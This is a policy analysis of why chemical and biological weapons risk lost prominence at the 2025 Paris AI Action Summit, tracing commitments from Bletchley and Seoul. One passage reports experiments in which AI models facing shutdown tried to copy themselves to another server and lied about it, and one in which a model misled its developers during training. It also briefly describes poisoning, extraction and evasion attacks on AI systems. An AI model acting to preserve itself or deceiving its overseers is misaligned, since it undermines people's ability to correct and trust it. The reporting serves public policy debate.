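# How chemical and biological weapons risk lost prominence at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit, and where the concern went

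## What the earlier summits had said and promised about chemical and biological weapons

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series of international summits on AI. The United Kingdom convened the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea and the United Kingdom led the second in Seoul in May 2024. Those two dealt mainly with "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. One danger governments discussed there was that such a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. In Paris the subject was missing from the leaders' statement and marginal in the programme. Determining whether governments had stopped worrying about it or had continued the work elsewhere requires a record of what they had said and promised beforehand.

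### Why governments worried

Making a chemical or biological weapon takes materials, equipment and tacit knowledge as well as instructions. Tacit knowledge is the practical skill that people learn at the bench and seldom write down. Governments feared that an AI model could supply some of the expertise a beginner lacks by answering questions, planning the work and explaining why an experiment had failed. The AI company Anthropic spent six months studying this with biosecurity experts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2023), told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that models could already supply some of the hard steps that search engines and textbooks do not cover, though "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that they would supply all of them within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. That October the British prime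 minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), warned in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that AI "could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons". In the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, which drew partly on intelligence, officials ranked digital threats such as hacking and fraud as more likely and more damaging up to 2025. They expected the need for physical supplies to keep obstructing sophisticated attacks, but judged that the obstacles had been falling and that AI could lower them faster.

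Official papers on the subject rely on the terms CBRN, uplift and threshold. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, the usual grouping of weapons of mass destruction. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used the term to define a class of dangerous models, including any that could substantially lower the barrier for "non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from a model compared with existing tools such as a search engine. A chatbot that only repeats what anyone can look up therefore adds little to the danger. A threshold is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which a developer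 must add safeguards or stop. Fixing it early makes it harder for a company to decide what counts as too dangerous after it has paid for the model.

In 2023 nobody could say how large the uplift was. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, acknowledged that experts disagreed about the size of the risk and that studies did not yet compare models with ordinary web search. Better measurements came later but have not settled the question. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared beginners who had access to language models with beginners who had only the internet, using biology problems solved on a computer. Accuracy was about 5% without the models and over 17% with them, although the models gave no advantage on one long-form virology test. Performance in a physical laboratory is harder to study, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance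 on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) points out that earlier hands-on experiments were rare and mostly very small or very short. In October 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still called the evidence on biological weapons "limited and contested". By February 2026 one study had found that models without safeguards helped substantially on tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon, while earlier studies had found small effects or none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described this as mixed evidence of real-world uplift.

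### Bletchley Park: biotechnology, but no weapons

Before the summit, the UK government, as host, narrowed the agenda to two kinds of risk in a scoping paper, *AI Safety Summit*. One was misuse, with biological and cyber attacks as the leading examples. The other was loss of control, in which an AI system might act against its operators' wishes and they might be unable to stop it. The government thought bias, misinformation and the automation of jobs were better left to other international bodies. Its programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), put misuse first in the first day's discussions, in a roundtable on "Risks to Global Safety" that covered biosecurity and cybersecurity.

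François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, chaired that roundtable, and its summary is the plainest statement on the subject to come out of Bletchley. According to the summary, the latest systems, GPT-4 and its equivalents, made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to do harm, for example by designing biological or chemical weapons. The non-binding summary appears in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which notes that Britain was publishing it as chair of the summit and not as government policy.

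The text that countries did agree to was vaguer. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they said they were "especially concerned" by risks "in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The declaration does not use the word "weapon" or refer to chemistry, terrorists or other non-state actors. A reader can infer a concern about biological weapons by combining "intentional misuse" with "biotechnology", but cannot infer one about chemical weapons.

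Sunak had been far blunter six days earlier. One likely reason for the difference is that the European Union and 28 countries, including China, India and France, had to accept the wording. This is an inference, since the published papers do not explain the drafting, but it fits what happened in Seoul, where China did not sign a text that named the weapons.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) also describes two agreements on follow-up work. Countries agreed to support a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and a smaller group of countries and companies agreed that governments should have a part in testing the next generation of models before release. Britain set up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and announced it as the world's first.

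### Seoul: the weapons named, by ministers

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries, including France, Britain and the United States, and of the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, which deals with safety, innovation and inclusivity and does not mention weapons. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union adopted a longer Ministerial Statement that names chemical and biological weapons explicitly. In paragraph 1.3, the ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using these weapons or their means of delivery.

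In the rest of the paragraph, the ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of non-state actors. Paragraph 1.4 treats loss of control in the same way. The Australian government published both texts in the collection *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

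The ministers "recognize" only that a model "could" pose a severe risk, and the paragraph does not oblige any government to test models for dangerous knowledge of biology or to keep them off the market. China's representatives took part in the discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but China is not on the list of signatories. The leaders' text, a day earlier, had left weapons out. The leaders' statement in Paris also omits them, which is a clear step back from what ministers had signed in Seoul, but a much smaller one from what leaders had signed there.

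Companies made a separate set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen firms signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. Four more, two of them Chinese, joined on 7 February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported, three days before the Paris summit opened. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it does about the results. The main steps were these:

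- Assess the risks of a model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during its training.
- Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how the company chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations.
- Explain which safeguards will keep the risk below the thresholds, including security for model weights, the numerical parameters that anyone would need in order to run a stolen copy.
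- Lay down in advance what happens when a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

This promise was stronger than anything governments had asked of themselves, but it was voluntary and carried no penalty. The companies chose their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They could define a threshold by a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards or the setting in which people use it, as long as it was possible to check whether the model had crossed the threshold. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

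The commitments do not mention chemical or biological weapons either, referring throughout to "severe risks". The closest they come is a line saying that thresholds should align with international agreements to which a company's home government is party, which would plausibly include the two conventions on those weapons. On paper, each company could decide whether its framework covered biology.

### What Paris was due to receive

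Between them, the two summits left three pieces of work to be finished in time for Paris.

1. The International AI Safety Report, as Bengio's "State of the Science" report came to be known. An interim version was ready for Seoul, where the ministers said they looked forward to the final one ahead of the French summit.
2. The companies' safety frameworks, which the signatories had promised to publish by then. Some kept the promise and some did not.
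3. Governments' proposals on thresholds. The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the point at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could create such risks.

The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, said evidence was growing that general-purpose AI lowered some barriers to chemical and biological weapons, for both novices and experts. Language models had improved substantially on tests of biological weapons expertise since the interim version in May 2024. The real-world effect remained unclear, partly because governments and companies keep the most relevant evidence secret and partly because the law forbids some of the tests that would settle it. People could disagree about how much this danger should weigh against others, but its loss of prominence in Paris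 can't be explained by scientists having found it less worrying than before.

The third item was the most closely connected with weapons, since it came from the same ministerial text that named them, but it was also the weakest promise. The British press release described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", and put biological and chemical weapons in the first bullet point. The ministers' text was softer, saying only that they "plan to collaborate", with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. No one was assigned to write the proposals, and a government that brought none would not have broken any commitment it had signed.

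### How to tell whether a concern has faded

Four tests follow from this record, and each has a baseline in Bletchley or Seoul.

The treatment of chemical and biological weapons in the agreed summit texts is the easiest evidence to check, but also the easiest to over-interpret. Negotiators cut words for many reasons, and the Bletchley declaration did not mention weapons even though biological misuse was at the top of that summit's agenda. The strictest comparison for the Paris text is paragraph 1.3 of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which France signed.

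The Bletchley programme shows the host's priorities more directly than the declaration does, because the host could set the programme without the consent of 28 governments. The first roundtable of the first day was on misuse.

Which officials attend also matters. Sunak argued that "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security", and the people in government who do this work are usually in intelligence, defence and biosecurity, not in ministries of technology or economic affairs. Bletchley is a mixed baseline, because technology and innovation ministers did much of the chairing, while the British analysis that framed the meeting drew on the intelligence agencies. If security and biosecurity officials stop attending summits but keep testing models at home, the concern has moved from the summits to national governments.

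The last test, which should count most, is whether anyone follows up on the earlier promises. Even in a year when no summit mentions biological weapons, a company can publish a threshold for them and a government institute can test a model against it. A communiqué can also repeat the Seoul wording exactly without the proposals on thresholds ever appearing.

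## How France built the Paris programme

Most of the thinking behind the Paris programme was published eleven months before the summit, in the report of a French government commission on AI. In September 2023 the government set up the commission of 15 experts, chaired by the economist Philippe Aghion and by Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive with a doctorate in AI. Early in 2024, as Bouverot was finishing the report, an aide to President Emmanuel Macron phoned to offer her the post of special envoy, in charge of preparing the summit. When she accepted, she had just spent several months deciding which dangers of AI deserved attention.

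### The commission's view of the weapons risk

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's report, *AI* (2024), is mostly a plan for France to catch up with the United States and China, using €5 billion of public money a year for five years. In a chapter called "Should we be afraid of AI?", the commission sorted the dangers into imperfections (errors, bias), malicious use, and systemic risks such as the concentration of power. A chart lists "Biosecurity" under malicious use, along with cybercrime, mass surveillance and disinformation. The commission discussed the subject in one sentence, writing that generative AI did not appear to make producing "physical, chemical or biological weapons any easier than an online search".

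This was the right comparison for judging uplift, but the evidence behind it was thin. The commission's footnote cites one study, by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, on large-scale biological attacks. Its findings cannot settle anything about chemical attacks, and because it was published in 2024, it could cover only models that existed by then. Still, it did make the comparison with web search that British officials had found lacking a few months earlier.

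The commission was similarly brisk about the larger fear that AI might threaten humanity. It called such prospects "still hypothetical" and said they could not be the "alpha and omega" of French policy, but it also called for vigilance and said France should acquire the means to evaluate the most advanced systems. A rebuttal, *Counter Expertise to the AI Commission Report*, accused the commission of mocking warnings about existential risk without scientific justification, confusing two open letters on the subject, and failing to apply the precautionary principle to potentially catastrophic risks. The complaint about mockery has some basis, because the commission's chapter includes an anti-electricity drawing from 1900 to show how new technologies frighten people.

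Two weeks after delivering the report, Aghion and Bouverot presented it to members of both houses of parliament. OPECST, the parliamentary office that assesses science and technology, published the transcript as *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024). Bouverot argued for examining AI's risks immediately, because people had noticed some of the dangers of social networks too late. She also suggested that hosting the next world summit could help France promote global governance of AI. The office's president, Senator Stéphane Piednoir, wanted the public to know more about AI so that there would be less science fiction and more action. "Action" later became part of the summit's name, and Bouverot used "science fiction" in her opening speech. There is no evidence that the organisers took either phrase from him, but French politicians were evidently drawing that contrast a year before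 the summit.

### From "Safety" to "Action"

The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit. South Korea dropped "Safety" from the title of the Seoul meeting and added innovation and inclusion as themes, as Pouget (2024) noted in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. France then called its meeting the AI Action Summit. Bouverot gave her reasons on a podcast, which Neuillé (2025) quotes in *From Safety To Action*. She thought that talk of safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so discouraged people from taking the initiative. After two summits, she also wanted to show that governments were "not just meeting to meet". Only the first reason is an objection to dwelling on risk, since the second would fit a summit on any subject, including weapons.

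The organisers divided the work into five tracks, each under its own envoy. They set out the plan in the official *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*.

| Track | Envoy | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Public Interest AI | Martin Tisné | Shared datasets, open models, a new global platform |
| Future of Work | Sana de Courcelles | Effects on jobs, negotiation between employers and workers |
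| Innovation and Culture | Roxanne Varza | Adoption of AI, infrastructure, copyright |
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | Safety, security, disinformation, technical standards |
| Global Governance of AI | Henri Verdier | Joining up existing international initiatives |

Safety had been the whole subject of the Bletchley summit, but in Paris it was only part of one of five tracks. Sessions ran in parallel, so nobody could attend them all. Working groups had been preparing for the summit since the summer of 2024, with more than 700 participants, though the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) puts the number at more than 800. The Trust group alone brought together over 20 states, the European Commission, some 50 civil society organisations and about 30 companies, so if it produced nothing on biology, the reason was not a lack of people.

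The summit was far larger than its predecessors. Britain had capped attendance at Bletchley at 100 people, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). France brought together nearly 100 countries, more than three times as many as Bletchley, and more than 1,000 people from business, research, the arts and civil society. CSIS judged that the numbers made consensus much harder but helped France attract investment. A British official told the consultancy DGA Group that the French had invited 1,000 people, "950 of whom were irrelevant" to the problems of frontier models (*Paris AI Action Summit*, 2025).

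A summit's size also affects what people can usefully discuss. Officials are unlikely to speak frankly in front of a thousand guests, some of them journalists, about the information a model can provide on pathogens. At a summit this large, detailed work on biological misuse would probably have moved to smaller meetings even if the host had been keen on it. The host could still have put a general session on the programme, as Britain had done.

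### What the organisers promised and what they produced

The press kit does not mention chemical or biological weapons, but under Trust in AI the organisers made two promises that bear on them. The summit's deliverables would address AI's effect on cybersecurity and "the serious risks that could result from malicious use", and the summit would take stock of the voluntary safety commitments that leading companies had made. Elsewhere in the kit, the organisers wrote that "no subject will be avoided". After Bletchley and Seoul, readers could reasonably have expected that to include biological weapons.

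The organisers kept the cybersecurity part of the promise. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency that Poupard had once run, handled the work. It is part of the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security. Its main product was a joint risk analysis, *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025). Nineteen agencies from 18 other countries co-signed it, including agencies from Britain, Germany, India and South Korea, but none from the United States or China.

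The analysis describes how an attacker could turn an AI system against its owner, and ANSSI's press release *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) gives an example of each method. In poisoning, the attacker alters the training data or the model's parameters so that the model later gives wrong answers, as when a security camera system learns to treat anyone in clothes of a certain colour as harmless. In extraction, the attacker recovers confidential material, such as the training data, from a finished system, as when a spy obtains a drug company's vaccine formula. In evasion, the attacker changes the input to fool the system, as when a fraudulent bank transfer is disguised to pass a filter. ANSSI considered ordinary hacking more plausible than any of these attacks for the time being.

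The vaccine formula is the closest the agency came to biology, and the worry there was industrial espionage. All these cases concern attacks on AI systems, whereas chemical and biological misuse means people using AI to attack something else. ANSSI deliberately excluded offensive uses of AI from its analysis because, it said, academic papers and other frameworks already covered them well. It did note that AI lowers the expertise needed for cyberattacks. Governments had the same worry about biological weapons, but ANSSI did not extend the point beyond hacking.

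On 11 February, while the leaders were meeting, ANSSI ran a crisis exercise at Campus Cyber, a centre for the French cybersecurity industry. The follow-up report, ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), records more than 200 professionals of 20 nationalities from 70 companies, with 50 facilitators and observers. Participants worked through two scenarios in which an attacker compromises the supply chain of an AI system, meaning the suppliers of its models, data and software. ANSSI designed the exercise because it thought that AI and cybersecurity experts did not cooperate enough with each other. The participants' recommendations included trying to break into models before deploying them, detecting poisoned training data and protecting model weights from theft. ANSSI then published the scenario as a free kit for other organisations. The advice on weights bears indirectly on weapons, because a thief who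 steals a model can strip out its safeguards, but the exercise did not cover a user asking a model for help with a pathogen.

ANSSI also held a meeting of the heads of partner cyber agencies. The French government listed further results under the heading of safer and more responsible AI, including a ranking of the security of AI systems, a European foundation for trustworthy AI, and a "Global AI Trust Challenge" run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The government did not mention weapons in its descriptions of these results.

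The companies' commitments received less attention. In the final statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada among others, the signatories "note the voluntary commitments" from the earlier summits but do not review them. CSIS reported that many of the companies had complied, but that none presented its safety framework at the event and that they used the stage to show new products. Transformer's *Leaked*, a news report on the draft statement, had already found no follow-up to what countries had promised at earlier summits. Before the summit, Bouverot had said that there were "already quite a lot of commitments" for AI companies and that the plan was to make the existing ones fit together.

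Yoshua Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*, an official product of the summit series, dealt with chemical and biological weapons at length. According to the consultancy DGA Group, a panel on its findings ended up at a side event, and other panels on AI safety were dropped from the official programme at the last minute. DGA Group does not say which panels were dropped or who decided this, so the claim needs some caution. CSIS supports the general picture, describing Bengio as "omnipresent" at the side events. NTI, an American security non-profit, also held a meeting with RAND on AI and the life sciences as an official side event. The main programme and the Trust track's published results contain nothing on chemical or biological misuse.

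### What Bouverot dismissed

Bouverot's best-known remarks can easily be misread as dismissing the whole Bletchley agenda. When she said "There's no evidence of that risk today" in an interview before the summit, she was referring to the possibility that an AI system might escape human control, which the Paris agenda did not mention. She described the period of the Bletchley summit, when ChatGPT was still new, as "a bit of a science fiction moment". At the opening ceremony she said it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world", according to China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025).

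None of these remarks is about weapons, so they do not amount to rejecting the risk of biological misuse. "No evidence" was an answer about loss of control. "Science fiction" is a natural label for machines that escape their makers, but it fits badly with a person asking a chatbot for laboratory advice, which does not require a machine with its own aims. The commission's sentence of March 2024, which relied on a comparison with web search, comes closest to rejecting the biological risk.

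By February 2025 the commission's judgement needed reconsidering, because the *International AI Safety Report* had just described the evidence of danger as growing, though still inconclusive. Bouverot said that she wanted to work "from the level of scientific consensus, whatever level of consensus is reached". By that standard, there was a good case for including biological misuse in the programme. The organisers neither repeated nor revised the commission's judgement in the press kit, and they kept the general category of serious malicious use. Most likely, the French discounted the risk in 2024 and then left it out along with loss of control, without making a new case for discounting it.

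The programme may also have favoured cybersecurity over biological risks because France had an established cybersecurity agency, partners abroad and an envoy who knew the field. For most of the preparation, it had no equivalent of the British AI safety institute to work on dangerous capabilities in biology. Neuillé reported that the government announced one, INESIA, on 3 February, a week before the summit. ANSSI recommended closer contact between cyber agencies and AI safety institutes, "clearly defining respective perimeters and responsibilities", which suggests that it saw AI risks beyond cybersecurity as the responsibility of others.

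Bouverot's critics included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. He said that people concerned about safety thought the subject had been "downgraded". To him this looked like a signal that France meant to "charge ahead" and place no obligations on companies that wanted to do business there. He thought "exactly the things" people had been writing about for ten years were now happening, and he could cite recent experiments as evidence. In December 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research put leading models into a fictional scenario in which they faced shutdown. Some tried, unsuccessfully, to copy themselves to another server, and sometimes lied when researchers asked why. The same month, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research showed a version of Anthropic's model Claude misleading its developers during training.

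Bengio relied less on proof than on the precautionary principle, under which governments act against a sufficiently grave danger before scientists agree about it, as they have on the environment and human cloning. He also said he fully shared the French organisers' wish to spread AI's benefits more widely, and did not think attention to extreme risks had to crowd out that goal.

Both replies are fair answers to "no evidence". The experiments took place in artificial settings and did not show that a deployed system could escape, but they made it hard to claim that there was nothing to discuss. Both replies also kept the public argument over the programme mostly on loss of control, although Bengio's principle applies at least as well to biological weapons, where the possible harm is enormous and the science is unsettled. France never had to explain why it was not building on the ministers'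 text from Seoul.

### The case for a broader summit

One good reason for France to widen the agenda was that AI was already harming people in ways the Bletchley summit had largely set aside. On that summit's opening day, Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, asked in London whether a faulty algorithm that throws an elderly man off his health plan is not "existential for him". Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who attended Bletchley, called the focus on existential risk "really problematic". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, thought this focus had "drowned out" other concerns and that much of the rhetoric offered policymakers nothing they could do now.

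Wachter and Mitchell were criticising Bletchley's treatment of existential risk. Mitchell asks whether policymakers can act on a worry, and biological misuse passes that test fairly easily, because by 2025 governments were already testing models for it and companies were publishing thresholds. If the organisers had used the same test to decide what to keep from the Bletchley agenda, biological misuse would have been among the first items kept.

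The argument about participation is stronger, though it is a better reason to add subjects than to leave out biological weapons. According to the organisers' press kit, seven countries took part in all the main international initiatives on AI and 119 took part in none. The organisers consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations, and reported that people around the world did not want to be passive consumers of AI services designed elsewhere. Countries with no say in frontier AI have every reason to care about access, languages and jobs. They also have reason to care about biological weapons, since a deliberately released disease would not stay in the countries that build the models. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, suggested that governments could join the two concerns by offering help with access to AI in return for a commitment to good safety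 practice.

The third French argument, against treating AI primarily as a matter of national security, bears most directly on weapons. Pouget traced the programme partly to French resistance to this "securitization" of AI, as he called it, by the United States and Britain. The French commission suspected that established firms benefited from talk of extreme risks, because such talk justified rules that newcomers would struggle to meet. Its example was an American requirement that computing providers tell the US government when foreigners train powerful models. The commission saw this as a way to slow foreign competitors, make economic espionage easier and reinforce American dominance. The requirement came from the Biden administration's Executive Order 14110, which also singled out CBRN weapons.

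From France's point of view, then, the weapons argument came with rules that could hurt French companies. Pouget thought the suspicion understandable but noted that the commission gave little weight to the similar reporting duties the order imposed on American firms. The danger could also be real even if a government had a commercial interest in it. Seven months before the summit, Pouget advised France to go beyond denying the American and British framing and offer its own way of dealing with the risks. France did so in cybersecurity, with Britain among the co-signatories, but offered no alternative approach for biology. It was open to some discussion of extreme risk, since in May 2024 it had issued a joint declaration with China that, as Neuillé describes it, addressed both safety and existential risks.

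### Was it a French industry fair?

Andrea Miotti of Control AI, a group that campaigns against existential risk from AI, said that France seemed to be turning a safety summit into "a French industry fair". The organisers hardly hid the commercial purpose. In the press kit, four pages presenting France as a world leader in AI come before the aims of the summit. They list the country's start-ups, computing centres and cheap nuclear electricity, and mention a bill to speed up permits for data centres. In his editorial Macron wrote that to lead in this century "we need to support our talents and our businesses". A Business Day at Station F, a large start-up campus, ran alongside the leaders' meeting, and France announced €109 billion of investment. Macron urged people to buy European AI, including AI from the French company Mistral. He also told the summit that France was going to "accelerate".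 *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, contrasts that line with the lack of significant progress on coordinating against risks.

Neuillé recounts that France had also tried earlier, with Germany and Italy, to loosen the EU's AI Act while it was being negotiated, amid arguments that strict rules could put Mistral out of business.

Promotion explains only part of the programme. The tracks on work and public interest AI did little for French companies in particular. The summit's main new venture, a fund called Current AI with an initial €400 million for public datasets and open tools, closely resembles one the commission proposed in 2024. France also held its cyber exercise on the same day as its Business Day, so courting investors does not require leaving out biological risks.

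Commercial interest may explain better why the programme included protecting AI systems from hackers but not preventing biological misuse. Protection from hackers makes customers more willing to buy AI systems, and the organisers called safety and security "central to trust". A threshold for biological misuse could stop a company from releasing a model. It most restricts developers that publish their models' weights, because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Open models were central both to Mistral's business and to the government's hopes of independence from American firms, so attention to biological misuse could have seriously hindered French strategy. This explanation is an inference from the interests involved, and no published document shows that the organisers reasoned this way. Mistral had accepted the principle of thresholds when it signed the Seoul commitments.

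## What the Paris statement said and left out

France could set the programme itself, but the leaders' statement needed the agreement of dozens of governments, many of which had raised chemical and biological weapons in writing in Seoul nine months earlier. The statement was non-binding and had six numbered paragraphs. Bletchley had produced a "declaration", and a favourable commentary on eTrade for all, a website about digital trade and development, interpreted the humbler name "statement" as a sign that France had deliberately reduced its ambitions.

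### Six priorities and three actions

The third and longest paragraph, in the English text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, sets six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- innovation, without a few companies dominating the market
- good effects on jobs and labour markets
- AI that is sustainable for people and the planet
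- better coordination of international governance.

The statement then lists three actions. Nine countries, including France, India, Germany, Kenya and Nigeria, founded a platform and "incubator" for public interest AI, to support shared data, models, computing power and technical help for poorer countries. The signatories also discussed AI's energy use and welcomed an observatory on the subject with the International Energy Agency. They wanted a network of observatories to study how AI affects work.

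Of the three actions, only the platform was a new institution that governments said they had already launched. On jobs, the signatories "recognize the need" for better shared knowledge. Two of the seven adjectives in the second priority concern safety, but none of the actions is mainly about it, though the platform's many tasks include auditing.

### The paragraph on trust and safety

The fifth paragraph, on "Trust and Safety", is three sentences long. The signatories first agree that the benefits of AI depend on both. They then commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". Finally, they promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", which chiefly means disinformation, and working on transparency.

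The statement uses the word "risks" nowhere else, so the only risk that leaders named in Paris was one that Britain had left to other forums in 2023.

The statement does not mention weapons, biology, chemistry, misuse, thresholds or severe risk. It also omits the *International AI Safety Report*, although the signatories support a future scientific panel at the United Nations. The Bletchley declaration at least mentioned biotechnology, an indirect hint at weapons risk, but the Paris statement contains nothing similar.

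The word "safety" appears four times in the statement, once in the name of the Bletchley summit, although some press reports claimed that it does not appear at all. A fairer complaint is that the statement contains so little about safety. Outside the fifth paragraph, the word occurs only in a call for "a global reflection" on subjects that also include gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection.

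The Paris statement "notes" the companies' Seoul commitments. Leaders had used the same verb in Seoul, as the Australian government's copy of their declaration shows, so it was not necessarily a snub. But the commitments were brand new then, with no progress to review, whereas by February 2025 the companies' frameworks were due. Frank Hersey, a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, saw an early draft in which the signatories promised "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved", so the drafters had considered following up on Seoul before dropping the idea. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, also reported that the work of the international network of AI safety institutes had dropped out of the text.

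### Does the civil-use footnote explain the omission?

The statement's omission of chemical and biological weapons may only reflect its scope. In the version released on 11 February by the Élysée, the French president's office, a footnote to the title of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits the text to "civil applications and use of AI only", in line with "the approach of previous Summits". Chemical and biological weapons would fall outside that scope if they are considered a military matter.

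This argument is weak, because the footnote most naturally reads as excluding the use of AI by armed forces, which is a different subject. The ministers in Seoul were worried about non-state actors and about models that anyone can buy or download. A terrorist who asks a public chatbot for help is misusing a civil product.

The appeal to earlier summits weakens the explanation further, because neither the Bletchley declaration nor the Seoul texts contain a civil-use limit. The only explanatory note in the declaration, as the UK government published it, is that "governments" and "countries" include international organisations. Those summits may have kept to civil AI in practice, but ministers in Seoul still named the weapons, so leaders in Paris could have done so under the same limit.

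The statement also does not apply the footnote strictly, since its fourth paragraph calls for respect for international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict.

The footnote may also have been added late. It is missing from the 30 January draft that Transformer printed but appears in a copy that the EU circulated on 7 February. This is weak evidence, because Transformer may have dropped the footnote when reproducing the draft. But neither version mentions the weapons. At most, the footnote would have given a reluctant delegation an argument against adding them, and there is no sign that any delegation needed one.

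### When the text was settled

The European Commission needed the member states' permission to endorse the statement for the EU, and the resulting paperwork dates the text quite closely. Drafting had begun by mid-December at the latest. *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* (Hersey, 2024) described a draft closing statement and plans for a new global forum on AI governance, to which the network of safety institutes would contribute.

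According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the Commission showed drafts to national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January, and on 4 February submitted a final version that reflected their comments. The same day, *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reported that the organisers had again scaled back their ambitions, including on human rights, job protection and the environment, so the cuts evidently extended beyond safety.

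Member states then had about a day to answer yes or no. The Council of the European Union's *Written Procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set a deadline of noon on 6 February. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that, after two extensions, the vote closed at 19:09 that day with every delegation in favour. Only Italy attached a comment, saying it wanted more details before deciding whether to join the public interest platform. No member state recorded any concern about how the statement treated safety.

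Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, published after the summit, described the final statement as identical to the draft the newsletter had leaked. The main text is the same apart from small details such as the number of countries, which the draft had left blank. An intermediate version from 7 February, in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), includes a sentence about "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In both the leaked draft and the final text, the signatories instead take note of discussions in international forums. The organisers could apparently still change a sentence after the EU had voted, but the paragraph on trust and safety is word for word the same in all three versions.

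The omission therefore came before the American and British refusals to sign, which became public on 11 February. It was neither a last-minute concession to get the two governments to sign nor a result of their refusal.

Earlier American pressure is harder to rule out. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025), a commentary for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, says the American delegation objected to references to existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the UN. But the final text discusses the environment and the UN at length, so it does not seem to have been drafted to satisfy Washington. Existential risk is also a different subject from chemical and biological misuse.

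Chemical and biological weapons seem more likely to have been absent from the start than removed during drafting. The leaked draft does not mention them, and neither do the passages MLex described from earlier drafts. This is a guess, because only fragments of those earlier drafts are public.

### What experts made of it

Most experts who commented on the leaked draft disliked it. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes". He also pointed out that it had nothing concrete on government testing of AI systems. This is the criticism most relevant to weapons, because governments learn through testing what information a would-be attacker could get from a model.

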